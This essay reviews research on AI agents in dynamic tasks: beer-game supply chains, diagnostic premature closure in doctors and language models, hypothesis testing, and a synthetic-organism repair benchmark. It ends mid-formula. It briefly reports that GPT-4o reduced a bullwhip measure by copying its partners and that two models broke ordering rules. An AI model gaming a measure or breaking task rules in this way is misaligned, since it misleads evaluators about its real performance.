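People often misjudge accumulation even when there are no delays or feedback. Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, gave MIT students graphs of water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw the water level. Many well-trained students drew it wrong. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, showed people a graph of customers entering and leaving a store. Nearly everyone could tell when the most customers entered,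 but fewer than half could tell when the most customers were in the store.

People tend to assume that a stock rises and falls with its inflow. Suppose 20 customers a minute enter a store and eight leave, and then the number entering drops to 12. The crowd is still growing by four a minute, but someone who looks only at the falling inflow will say the crowd is shrinking. The supply line in the beer game is also a stock. Orders add to it, deliveries reduce it, and players usually have to work out its size themselves.

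Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly when they repeated the game, contrary to earlier findings. Student teams who play once in a class are therefore a modest standard for an AI agent to beat.

### AI teams against student teams

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with AI agents. Each agent had one role and saw only what a human player in that role would see. The human baseline came from more than 100 students at Georgia Tech, who played in teams of four to eight. The researchers dropped one team, whose cost of $208,920 was an outlier, and averaged the other eleven.

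| Team | Cost over 20 weeks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 |
| Students, average | $3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $2,080 |
| Students, middle team | $1,735 |
| Small Qwen model | $728 |
| Students, best team | $696 |
| Small Qwen model with a budget limit and shared demand data | $652 |

The best configuration, shown in the last row, had costs 80% below the student average. The older models had costs two to four times the student average. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke the ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

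The student average is a poor guide to typical play because four of the eleven teams had costs between about $4,700 and $8,800, which pulled the average well above the median team's cost. Seven teams beat GPT-5 mini's average result, even though that model's cost was a third below the student average. The best AI configuration beat the median student team by 62% but the best student team by only 6%. The evidence supports the claim that good AI agents avoid the very high costs that many student teams run up, but it gives much less support to the claim that they play better than capable students.

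AI agents also fell far short of good play. The best AI team's costs were three times Sterman's benchmark of about $200, which was for a game almost twice as long. The delays in the two versions may not match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain the gap.

The smallest model did best. Long and colleagues call it Qwen-3 4B in their text and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in their list of 20-week costs, so it has either four or three billion parameters, far fewer than the 70 billion of Llama 3.3 70B, which did worst. Long and colleagues credit the newer models' better results to their reasoning ability, but a model this small is unlikely to reason better than GPT-5 mini, whose costs were three times as high. The smaller model may have ordered more cautiously.

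### The same game thirty times

Long and colleagues then had each AI team play a 25-week game 30 times, with the same demand, prompts and rules. The results varied widely from run to run.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Small Qwen model | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

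They call the underlying pattern "agent bullwhip". It concerns how much the same player's orders in the same week vary between runs, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders swing over the weeks of one game. With the Qwen model, the retailer's orders in a given week hardly differed between runs, but the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew from week to week, because an unusual early order changes the stock and backlog on which later orders depend.

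Long and colleagues held customer demand at four cases a week throughout to rule it out as the cause, but the orders still drifted apart. They also had the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and took the most common order. This should have helped if the problem were only randomness in the wording of answers, but the runs differed as much as before. They conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy.

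A simplified model in the same work shows how small differences grow. Each player forecasts demand and aims for a target of θ weeks' expected demand. The value λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the latest order changes the forecast. From one stage to the next, the variance of orders then grows at least by the factor

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If every player's target includes random variation with variance σ², the variance of the retailer's orders is at least 2σ², and the variance of the factory's orders is at least 2σ² × (1 + 2.6 + 2.6² + 2.6³), or about 56σ².

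In this model every player subtracts all outstanding orders from the target, which amounts to Sterman's rule with a = 1 and b = 1. Agent bullwhip can therefore arise even when players fully account for the supply line, so finding it doesn't show that agents neglect what they have ordered.

Student teams varied even more. Their costs in the 25-week games ranged from $1,583 to $14,755, excluding one outlier of nearly $80,000. But each student team had different people, while the AI teams varied despite being copies of one model in the same situation. A company that saw GPT-5 mini do well in one run could still get a run that cost twice the average the next time.

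### Budget limits, shared data and training

The simplest remedy was a budget limit. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed sum and rejected orders that exceeded it, which stopped agents from ordering huge amounts when they ran out of beer. In the 20-week game, this cut costs by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 39% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for GPT-5 mini and 3% for the Qwen model. In the longer game, a limit of twice total customer demand lowered the Qwen model's average cost by 22% and its worst result by 45%. Agents don't learn anything about delays from the limit, and whoever sets it has to know roughly how much customers will buy.

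When a fifth agent that could see the whole chain told the players the current customer demand, costs fell for every model, by between 7% (Qwen) and 38% (GPT-4o mini). When the agent also gave them five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, to below the student average, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone.

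Telling agents how much beer was on its way gave little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse. This suggests that missing this information wasn't the only reason they went wrong.

The wording of the goal also mattered. When Long and colleagues told the models to minimize a weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total cost, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. Costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen, although the researchers call the effect on advanced models negligible. Since the task hadn't changed, a ranking of models from this game may depend on a single sentence in the prompt.

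Reinforcement learning had the largest effect on reliability. In this method, the model plays a batch of games, and training makes the decisions from the lower-cost games more likely. Long and colleagues trained the Qwen model on games with random demand and tested it on the standard step in demand from four to eight. Its average cost over 25 weeks fell from $1,585 to $952, and its worst result fell from $2,847 to $1,353. The best student team in the 25-week games paid $1,583.

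Training worked only when all four roles shared one model. When the researchers trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the team did worse than with no training. They attribute this to the lack of a common goal. But the best version of the shared training also rewarded each decision based on that player's own later costs. The benefit may therefore come from training one model in all four positions at once, so that the model acting as wholesaler has also been trained as the retailer that depends on the wholesaler.

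### Other tasks with delayed stock

In a 2026 pilot study, *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?*, each participant manages a production process alone. The process has two stocks, and the participant sets its input once a day for 25 days to make the output match a target. ChatGPT agents did better than people, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule based on Little's Law, under which the amount of work in a process equals the rate at which it leaves times the average time it spends inside. If eight units should come out each day and each takes four days, the process must hold 32 units. The same multiplication gives the desired supply line in Sterman's rule. Since the agents had no partners in this task, unpredictable partners can't be the whole reason they fall short in the beer game.

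Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, measured particular biases in five models, all older than the best models of 2026: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Qwen-2.5-72B. One task was the newsvendor problem, in which the agent orders stock for a single period and throws away what it can't sell. People tend to order too close to average demand. Zhao and colleagues scored this bias from 0, for the best order, to 1, for an order equal to average demand. If average demand is 100 and the best order is 150, an agent that orders 110 has gone a fifth of the way from the average to the best order, so it scores 0.8.

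GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the task, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.405 in one case. DeepSeek-V3 reached 1.375, meaning it moved away from the average in the wrong direction. Only Gemini-2.5-flash-lite showed no such bias. The models were less prone than people to chase the previous period's demand.

In the beer game, all five models produced a bullwhip effect, and Gemini's was the largest. At one point in the chain, its orders varied 29 times as much as the orders coming in. Evidently, a model can solve a one-off inventory problem correctly and still lose control when the effects of its decisions reach it weeks later. Sharing information among the players reduced the bullwhip effect. For Qwen-2.5-72B, two such ratios fell from 13.8 and 23.1 to 4.5 and 10.7. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, which would look like excellent control by this measure alone, but Zhao and colleagues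 found that it was copying its partners.

Prompting Qwen to reflect improved its newsvendor score, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.255. Reflection had not helped Putz-Osterloh's Tailorshop players, but the newsvendor problem has a formula that a model can recover by reconsidering the problem carefully.

*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on the beer game and also includes a simulated project business. In the beer game, the agent plays only the retailer, and demand jumps from 100 to 400 units in week 2. Fixed formulas run the other three stages. They correct for stock and backlog but not for the supply line of goods already on order.

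With simple step-by-step prompting, the 25-week game cost about $21,000 for GLM-5.2, $25,000 for DeepSeek-V3, $47,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $54,000 for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse than its predecessor. DeepSeek-V3's costs also varied with the harness, from $19,400 when several copies of the model discussed each decision to $56,100 when the harness supplied notes on useful reasoning patterns. Five of the seven methods tried with DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended at the same rounded cost, so the model probably placed nearly the same orders in those runs. Yang and colleagues didn't test people on this task, so the results can't show whether these models beat human retailers.

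### Do agents count what they have ordered?

None of these studies reports a value of b for AI agents. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*. They ran teams of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 through a 20-week beer game in which weekly demand varied randomly between zero and eight cases. They ran each setup 32 times, then fitted an equation much like Sterman's to see how the teams' orders changed with stock and with goods on order.

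An agent that gives equal weight to goods on order and goods in stock should reduce its next order by the same amount for ten extra cases of either. In every setup, goods on order had the weaker effect (p < 0.001). This held for GPT-5 as well as the older models, and for agents that could see the stock and backlog of the whole chain. Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI agents, like people, underweight the supply line, meaning goods ordered but not yet received.

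The test by Jiang and colleagues shows the direction of the error but not its size. The size is given by b, the effect of cases on order divided by the effect of cases in stock. For example, if ten extra cases in stock reduce an order by five, and ten extra cases on order reduce it by two, then b is 0.4, close to the human average. Jiang and colleagues report only the significance of the difference between the two effects, which would be the same whether b was 0.9 in every game or close to zero. We therefore don't know whether agents make this mistake less than people do.

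Their comparison with people, which measured how much orders varied within a game, follows the same pattern as the student baseline. In two earlier experiments with people, the averages were 8,434 and 1,148, against 29 to 58 for the AI teams. But the medians were 20 and 31 for people and 12 to 23 for the AI teams. A few games with extreme variation account for nearly all of the human average, and orders in a typical human game did not vary much more than in a typical game with GPT-4.1. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, similarly found that older models often reproduced the average effects seen in people but missed the spread of human responses. They tested the models on nine experiments from operations research, including Croson and Donohue's beer game.

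Low cost can't replace an estimate of b, because a cautious retailer can keep costs low while ignoring the cases on order. If the retailer in the worked example has a b of 0 but closes only a tenth of the gap each week instead of half, the largest order is 10 cases. The retailer owes beer for longer, until week 11, but never builds up a large stock. Over 20 weeks the cost is about $76, less than the $98 paid by the retailer who counted every case on order.

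Jiang and colleagues found the same thing in practice. Four GPT-5 agents that could see the whole chain had a total cost of $412, against $642 for GPT-4.1 agents without that view. The GPT-5 team still gave too little weight to its supply line. When agents didn't share information, putting one stronger model in a team of weaker ones, in any role above the retailer, lowered that model's own costs but raised the total for the chain.

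Long and colleagues also say that their untrained agents neglect beer on the way, but they didn't measure how orders respond to it. Their sample prompt gives the retailer its stock, its backlog, the incoming order, its last order and its last delivery, and leaves a slot for information about the supply line. If that slot is empty and the harness keeps no record of earlier weeks, an agent can't add up what it has ordered, however well it reasons about delays. An estimate of b is informative about the model only if the model was given SL or could reconstruct it. One direct way to estimate b is to show an agent two situations that differ only in the number of cases on order, then two that differ only in stock, and compare how much its order changes in each pair.

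## Do AI agents settle on an explanation too early?

Language models from 2024 and 2025 often settled on an explanation too early. They mostly tested their first guess by looking for confirmation, and they gave diagnoses before asking enough questions. In October 2026, Microsoft reported that an AI system that questions simulated patients and orders tests diagnosed hard cases with 83% accuracy, compared with 36% for physicians. These figures don't show how often the system settled too early. Research on doctors helps interpret these findings because it explains how people settle too early and why refusing to settle can do as much harm.

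### Thirty-nine doctors and a blocked breathing tube

Jenny Rudolph observed 39 anesthesia residents in a simulated operating room, with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2007) describes the scenario, which runs for about 25 minutes. A 29-year-old woman urgently needs her appendix out, but too little air reaches her lungs and the oxygen in her blood slowly falls. Several diagnoses look plausible, and there is evidence against all of them except a breathing tube partly blocked by mucus. Treating anything else brings no lasting improvement.

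*Doing System Dynamics Collaboratively w/Social Scientists*, by Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, includes a transcript in which one doctor notes that the patient has a history of asthma and treats her for bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways. After a dose of epinephrine, her blood oxygen is 88%, down from 89%, but the doctor says she is "just starting to turn the corner."

Rudolph sorted what the doctors said and did into four modes. The last two columns are averages.

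| Mode | Doctors | Solved the problem | Diagnoses considered | Treatment steps tried for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

Stalled doctors couldn't form a diagnosis they trusted enough to act on. Fixated doctors formed one quickly, came back to it ten times on average, and mostly repeated the same treatment, so they both closed prematurely and persisted against the evidence. Vagabonding doctors, a term from Dörner, jumped between more diagnoses than any other group but rarely tested one far enough to confirm it or rule it out. More doctors failed by vagabonding than by fixating.

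Rudolph defined the adaptive mode partly by how systematically doctors worked through the treatment steps, and in this case working through those steps was also how a doctor would find the plug. The table's link between the adaptive mode and success is therefore partly built into the definition.

### How one loop produces three of the modes

Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll turned these observations into a mathematical model, which they published in a journal in 2009. The model follows one doctor minute by minute, using four quantities that each run from 0 to 1:

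- A is the share of tests and treatments completed for the current diagnosis. It grows by (1 − A) / 8 per minute.
- C is how far the available cues support the diagnosis. It equals P₀ + A × (T − P₀), where P₀ is how plausible the diagnosis seemed when the doctor took it up, and T is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- P is how plausible the doctor finds the diagnosis now. It changes by (w × C + 1 − w − P) / 2 per minute, where w = (1 − P)^k is the weight the doctor gives to the cues.
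- Q is how plausible the next alternative seems. It grows by (1 − Q) / 4 per minute, and more slowly once P is above 0.5. When Q exceeds P, the doctor switches to the alternative, and A and Q start again from zero.

The weight w falls as a doctor becomes surer of a diagnosis, so the cues count for less and the doctor becomes surer still. The value k sets the strength of this loop. Suppose P and C are both 0.5, so the cues give no reason to change anything. With k = 1, the weight is 0.5 and the doctor reads the cues as if they supported the diagnosis at 0.75. With k = 0.15, the weight is 0.9 and the doctor reads them as 0.55.

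In the simulations, the first three diagnoses are wrong and the fourth is right. The equations give these results:

| k | First diagnosis (wrong) | Fourth diagnosis (right) | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P keeps rising and reaches 0.93 by minute 25 | The doctor never gets to it | Fixated |
| 0.5 | The doctor drops it after about 4 minutes | The doctor takes it up around minute 15 and keeps it | Adaptive |
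| 0.15 | The doctor drops it in under 3 minutes | The doctor takes it up around minute 7 and drops it about 4 minutes later | Vagabonding |

The doctor in the last row attends most closely to the evidence but still fails. When it gives up the right diagnosis, only about 40% of its tests are complete, and most of the confirming evidence hasn't arrived.

Changing either of two other parameters can let this doctor keep the right diagnosis, even with the same k. The first is the pace of testing. The 8 in the first equation stands for eight minutes, and Morrison and colleagues found that any value below about seven is enough. The second is the pace at which alternatives develop. Raising the 4 in the last equation to 8 also works, because the alternative diagnosis then takes longer to overtake the right one. If testing and the development of alternatives are both extremely slow, the model stalls.

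A little stubbornness is therefore useful, since it keeps a doctor on one diagnosis long enough to test it. *From the Archives*, a later summary of the 2009 article, describes confirmation bias as helpful for this kind of problem solving and warns that training people out of fixation may push them into vagabonding.

The evidence for the model is limited. The researchers built it from data on the same 39 doctors whose behavior it reproduces, and they had no earlier research to guide them on the shape of w. The model shows that a single loop could produce three of the modes, but nobody measured k in these doctors.

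### Guessing a rule from three numbers

The closest controlled test of how AI agents handle a first guess comes from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 is told that it fits, and learns little. Trying 1, 2, 3 would refute the guess, because that triple also fits the rule. Six people named the right rule at their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the rest.

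*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a version of this task. Each game started with a triple that fitted four possible rules. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its guess, proposed a triple, and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. The models were Qwen3 in three sizes (each with and without step-by-step reasoning), Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them are well behind the best models of December 2026.

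Success rates over 80 games ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model proposed more triples that agreed with its guess than triples that contradicted it. Gemini proposed about two contradicting triples for every three agreeing ones, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning proposed one for every seven.

The researchers then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. They prompted the models either to pick a property of their last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property, or to find two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. For the models that reasoned step by step, the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. For the others, the first prompt helped slightly and the second lowered their average success. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers to the first prompt, so that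 it no longer needed the prompt. The trained model was better at correcting itself in competition mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of the problems in one set, up from 33%. A larger model improved too little to rule out chance.

The share of contradicting triples is only a rough measure of bias. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of contradicting to agreeing triples fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A triple that agrees with a guess can also reveal that the guess is wrong. Suppose the first triple is −9, 55, −71, and the model guesses that all the numbers must be odd, when the real rule is that the middle number is the largest. The triple 1, 3, 5 agrees with the guess and 2, 8, 4 contradicts it, but testing either one would show that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which psychologists raised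 against Wason in the 1980s, and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad.

Models must also guess in every round of the game, and wrong guesses carry no penalty. The game therefore shows more about how models choose tests than about when they stop testing.

### Varying one thing at a time

If an agent changes several things at once, it can't tell which of them caused the result. Suppose the hidden formula is A + B/C and the agent starts with A = 2, B = 6 and C = 3, which gives 4. If it raises A to 3 and B to 9 together, the output rises to 6, and the agent doesn't know how much of the increase came from A. If it raises only A, the output rises to 5. If it then resets A and raises only B, the output is again 5, so adding 3 to B has the same effect as adding 1 to A. Changing C alone shows that the effect of B depends on C.

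Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, asked seven models to discover 174 formulas of this kind, with three to five variables. All the models were old by then, and the strongest were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Without examples or guidance, their success rates ranged from 0.6% to 16.1%. In the runs that the researchers annotated, only 21.6% of the agents' experiments changed a single variable. The others changed several at once or repeated an earlier setting.

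In a guided version, agents received instructions to vary one thing at a time, prompts to reason about each result, and checks on their hypotheses. The share of one-variable experiments rose to 91.6%. The success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.7% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 6.3% to 20.1% for Qwen2.5-32B. With the checks alone, these models reached only 13.2% and 8.6%. GPT-4o gained as much from the checks alone as from all three.

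Better experiments didn't solve the problem. In another condition, the researchers collected the data themselves, one variable at a time, and gave them to the models. Llama 3.3 70B still found only 14.9% of the formulas, the same share as when it chose its own experiments under otherwise identical conditions. GPT-4o did slightly worse with the prepared data. These models failed largely because they couldn't work out a formula from good data.

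Knežević and colleagues also report that agents tended to commit early, then adjusted their first formula to fit new results when they should have reconsidered it. Qwen2.5-32B repeated old hypotheses most often, at a rate of 44%. That looks like premature closure, though a model that can't think of a better formula would also repeat itself. The researchers say only that the behavior may reflect confirmation bias.

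Prior beliefs helped in this task. Llama 3.3 70B found 38.5% of 26 formulas from real science when the variables had names like A and B, and all of them when it saw the usual symbols and their meanings. In Beckmann's cherry tree experiment, by contrast, familiar labels stopped people from learning. The results probably differ because the scientific labels suggested the right formula, while people's ideas about cherry trees didn't match Beckmann's equations. A test that uses only familiar, truthful labels could therefore hide premature closure, because an agent that accepts its first idea would usually be right.

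Varying one thing at a time also has limits. Jhaveri and colleagues also used a puzzle in which a machine lights up only when certain objects are on it together. An agent that tries each object alone will never make the machine light up. It has to start with all the objects on the machine and remove them one by one. In a system with delays, the agent must also wait for each change to take effect before making the next.

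### Oral examinations for AI doctors

Medical cases come closer to the situation of Rudolph's residents, because the agent has to decide what to ask and when to stop. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) describes such a test, built from published case reports, 990 of which passed physician review. The agent first questions and examines a simulated patient and gives a provisional diagnosis. It then orders laboratory tests and scans before giving a final diagnosis.

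| Model | Correct with all information supplied | Correct after its own investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 23% |
| Grok 3 mini | 60% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52% | 23% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47% | 21% |

Most of the models lost at least half their accuracy when they had to gather the facts themselves, so lack of medical knowledge can't be the main reason for their mistakes. Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by cause. It attributed 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 (39%) to premature closure, 90 to inadequate tests and 9 to errors in diagnosis codes.

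That count depends on how the sorting model classified each transcript. The two largest groups are also hard to separate, since an agent that never thought of the right disease and then stopped could belong in either. The rules of the examination may also raise the count, because an agent moves on to tests once it has given its provisional diagnosis and can't go back to ask the patient about a scan result.

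The agents did revise their diagnoses. Between the two diagnoses, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed about three candidate diseases per case and added about two, and its accuracy rose from 17% to 35%. But all six agents tended to become more confident in the diagnoses they kept, whether or not these were correct. The model of Rudolph's doctors has a similar loop, in which holding a diagnosis is enough to make it seem more plausible.

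### Why did Microsoft's system do so much better?

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) also asks questions and orders tests one step at a time. Microsoft published its results in *Science* on October 22, 2026. According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), the system was right on 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

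The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because the physicians were generalists, and in a hospital, specialists or a whole team would handle cases like the 304. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that in an earlier round, Microsoft's 21 physicians had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and scored 19.9%. Access to references helps, but it closes only a small part of the gap between the physicians and the system.

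The underlying model is one likely reason for the difference from the oral examinations. Chiu and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, while MAI-DxO did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the study's data show that much of the improvement came from stronger base models, and that Microsoft's orchestration amplified it.

The orchestration assigns separate roles to copies of a model. One lists possible diagnoses, another chooses informative tests, and another watches the cost. Another, Dr. Challenger, looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it. This role directly targets premature closure, but the 83% score is for the whole system and doesn't isolate Dr. Challenger's contribution.

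The two tasks also use different cases and different rules for scoring and for moving between questions and tests, so the 83% and Gemini's 35% aren't directly comparable. Both draw on published case reports that a model may have read in training, and a model that remembers a case can stop early and still be right.

The evidence therefore suggests that the model is the largest factor and that the orchestration helps somewhat. The task's contribution is unknown. The evidence also shows that premature closure in older models was not a fixed limit on AI agents. It is still unclear whether the newest models close early less often or just make better first guesses. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

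### Keeping rival causes open

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) measured the effect of giving a recent model an explicit procedure for keeping rival explanations open. The test used 100 solved problems from technical forums, such as a water pump that sometimes fails to start. A simulated user who didn't know the solution answered the agent's questions.

Their method gives a model three jobs. It interviews the user and proposes a diagnosis, keeps a written list of possible causes with a weight for each, and looks for an observation that would count against the leading cause and asks about it. If the first two jobs produce different diagnoses, the agent asks a question that could separate them. If they agree, it still questions the shared diagnosis as long as a concrete rival remains unchallenged and it hasn't used all 20 of its questions.

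After each informative answer, the software multiplies each cause's weight by a factor based on how well the cause fits the answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. No single answer can favor one cause over another by more than a factor of two. Suppose a faulty pressure switch has a weight of 0.6 and a worn starting capacitor 0.4. The user says the motor hums when it fails to start, which suggests that power is reaching it. If this answer favors the capacitor by the full factor of two, the weights become 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43 for the switch and 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57 for the capacitor. Unlike the doctor in Morrison and colleagues' model, the formula doesn't discount evidence against a cause that already has a high weight, although the language model that rates the fit could still be biased.

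Marozzo and Liò used Gemini 3.8 Flash and graded each final diagnosis from 0 to 100, with partial credit for naming the right part of the machine.

| Method | Score | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | 61.5 | 2.5 |
| Direct answer | 67.3 | 0 |
| ReAct | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Five questions, then answer | 72.3 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning with questions | 72.8 | 3.7 |
| Investigator | 79.2 | 5.2 |

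The number of questions doesn't explain the lead, because an agent that always asked five questions scored about seven points lower. The lead is still uncertain because the 95% intervals for the top two methods (72.7 to 83.7 and 66.8 to 79.8) overlap, and because Gemini 3.8 Flash also simulated the user and did the grading. The investigator's lead over reasoning with questions was similar when GPT-5.6 Terra (6.2 points) or Claude Sonnet 5 (7.7 points) did the investigating.

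Tree of Thoughts, which explores many lines of reasoning and prunes the weaker ones, listed 21 causes per case, compared with the investigator's nine. It did worse than answering immediately. Like the vagabonding doctors, it produced many ideas and gathered little evidence to choose between them. Its list usually contained a good answer, and it would have scored 84.0 if it had always picked the best one.

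Marozzo and Liò also removed parts of the investigator one at a time. The score fell to 74.0 without the search for contrary evidence, to 75.0 without the follow-up questions, and only to 78.5 with the weights frozen. The benefit seems to come from looking for evidence that could overturn the leading cause, and hardly at all from updating the weights.

In a final test, the user's description of each of ten problems included a plausible but wrong suggestion about the cause. The investigator adopted the suggested cause in two cases, and its average score fell from 80 to 76.

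## Can an agent repair a system it cannot explain?

AI agents can repair a system without finding out what was wrong with it. In an experiment published in November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty simulated organisms to health but named the right fault in only 11 of them. Factory managers also treat symptoms, but for other reasons, and some do so even when they know the cause.

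### Why quick repairs attract managers

Writers on management call this pattern "shifting the burden". Peter Senge described it in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), according to isee systems' *Shifting the Burden* (2010). The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* gives the example of an insurance branch that receives claims too complex for its staff. Two loops can relieve the pressure:

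- Quick loop: complex claims pile up → the branch calls in experts from the central office → the pile shrinks.
- Slow loop: complex claims pile up → the branch trains its own adjusters → after a delay, they clear the claims themselves.

Whenever the quick loop works, the branch has less reason to start the slow one. As a side effect of the quick loop, talented adjusters leave for the central office or another company, where the interesting work is, so the branch becomes even less able to handle complex claims. Unlike Dörner's "repair service" players, who moved from one problem to the next, this branch keeps applying the same remedy to the same problem.

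Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, found a similar structure in more than a dozen case studies of firms. A firm that misses its target can get people to work harder, which raises output immediately but only while the extra effort lasts. It can also improve the process, which takes time but raises the output of every later hour. Repenning and Sterman treat capability, the process's output per hour of work, as a stock that increases with improvement and decreases with wear.

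Once people have no spare hours left, they make time for production by cutting maintenance and training. Output rises at first because capability doesn't fall right away. When capability does fall, the firm misses its target by a wider margin, and people cut maintenance and training further. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

Suppose a team works 40 hours a week and spends five of them on improvement. Its capability is 10 units per hour of production. Capability falls by 5% a week, and each hour of improvement adds 0.1, so five hours offset the loss. The team makes 35 × 10 = 350 units a week. The table shows its weekly output if it keeps to five hours, stops improving or doubles its improvement time.

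| Week | No improvement | Five hours | Ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 350 | 300 |
| 3 | 361 | 350 | 329 |
| 4 | 343 | 350 | 343 |
| 5 | 326 | 350 | 356 |
| 10 | 252 | 350 | 411 |
| 20 | 151 | 350 | 487 |

A manager who compared the three policies after three weeks would choose the worst one.

Managers may also learn the wrong lesson from their success. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager needs six more productive hours per person each week and pressures the workers. They find two hours by cutting breaks and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees a gain of six hours, concludes that the workers had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of harder work threefold. This is premature closure, and the apparent success of the pressure strengthens the manager's belief.

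*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) draws on 64 interviews at a US carmaker to explain why correcting defects takes priority over preventing them. Defective parts pile up on the factory floor, while the worn tool that produces them is easy to overlook. An extra hour of production has a fairly certain result, but an hour spent looking for a cause may yield nothing. Accounting systems also record the money already spent on a defective part, but the value of preventing a defect is hard to assess.

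People sometimes chase symptoms even though they know the cause, so symptom-chasing can occur without premature closure. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, members of a team had known for eight years that butane was being wastefully burned and how to stop it, but believed they had no time or resources to do so. When the team did act, it stopped the waste in two weeks for $5,000, saving $1.5 million a year.

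The refinery had adopted a maintenance program built around the Manufacturing Game, a microworld developed at the chemical company Du Pont. When players start planning their maintenance, costs rise and running time falls at first, but later both improve. At Lima, maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, and managers who had seen this initial rise in the game kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. The game may explain only part of this improvement, because the threat of closure also motivated the staff who stayed.

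### Twenty genes and one fault

If an agent has a fixed number of experiments and no production target, lack of time can't explain why it repairs the wrong thing. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that creates such a task by generating synthetic organisms. Each organism in the main experiment has 20 genes, three external signals and three phenotypes (measurable traits such as growth rate). The names are all invented, so an agent can't look the organism up.

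Each gene's activity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the other genes:

new activity of gene i = σ(β × (Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ + cᵢ + bᵢ)) + noise

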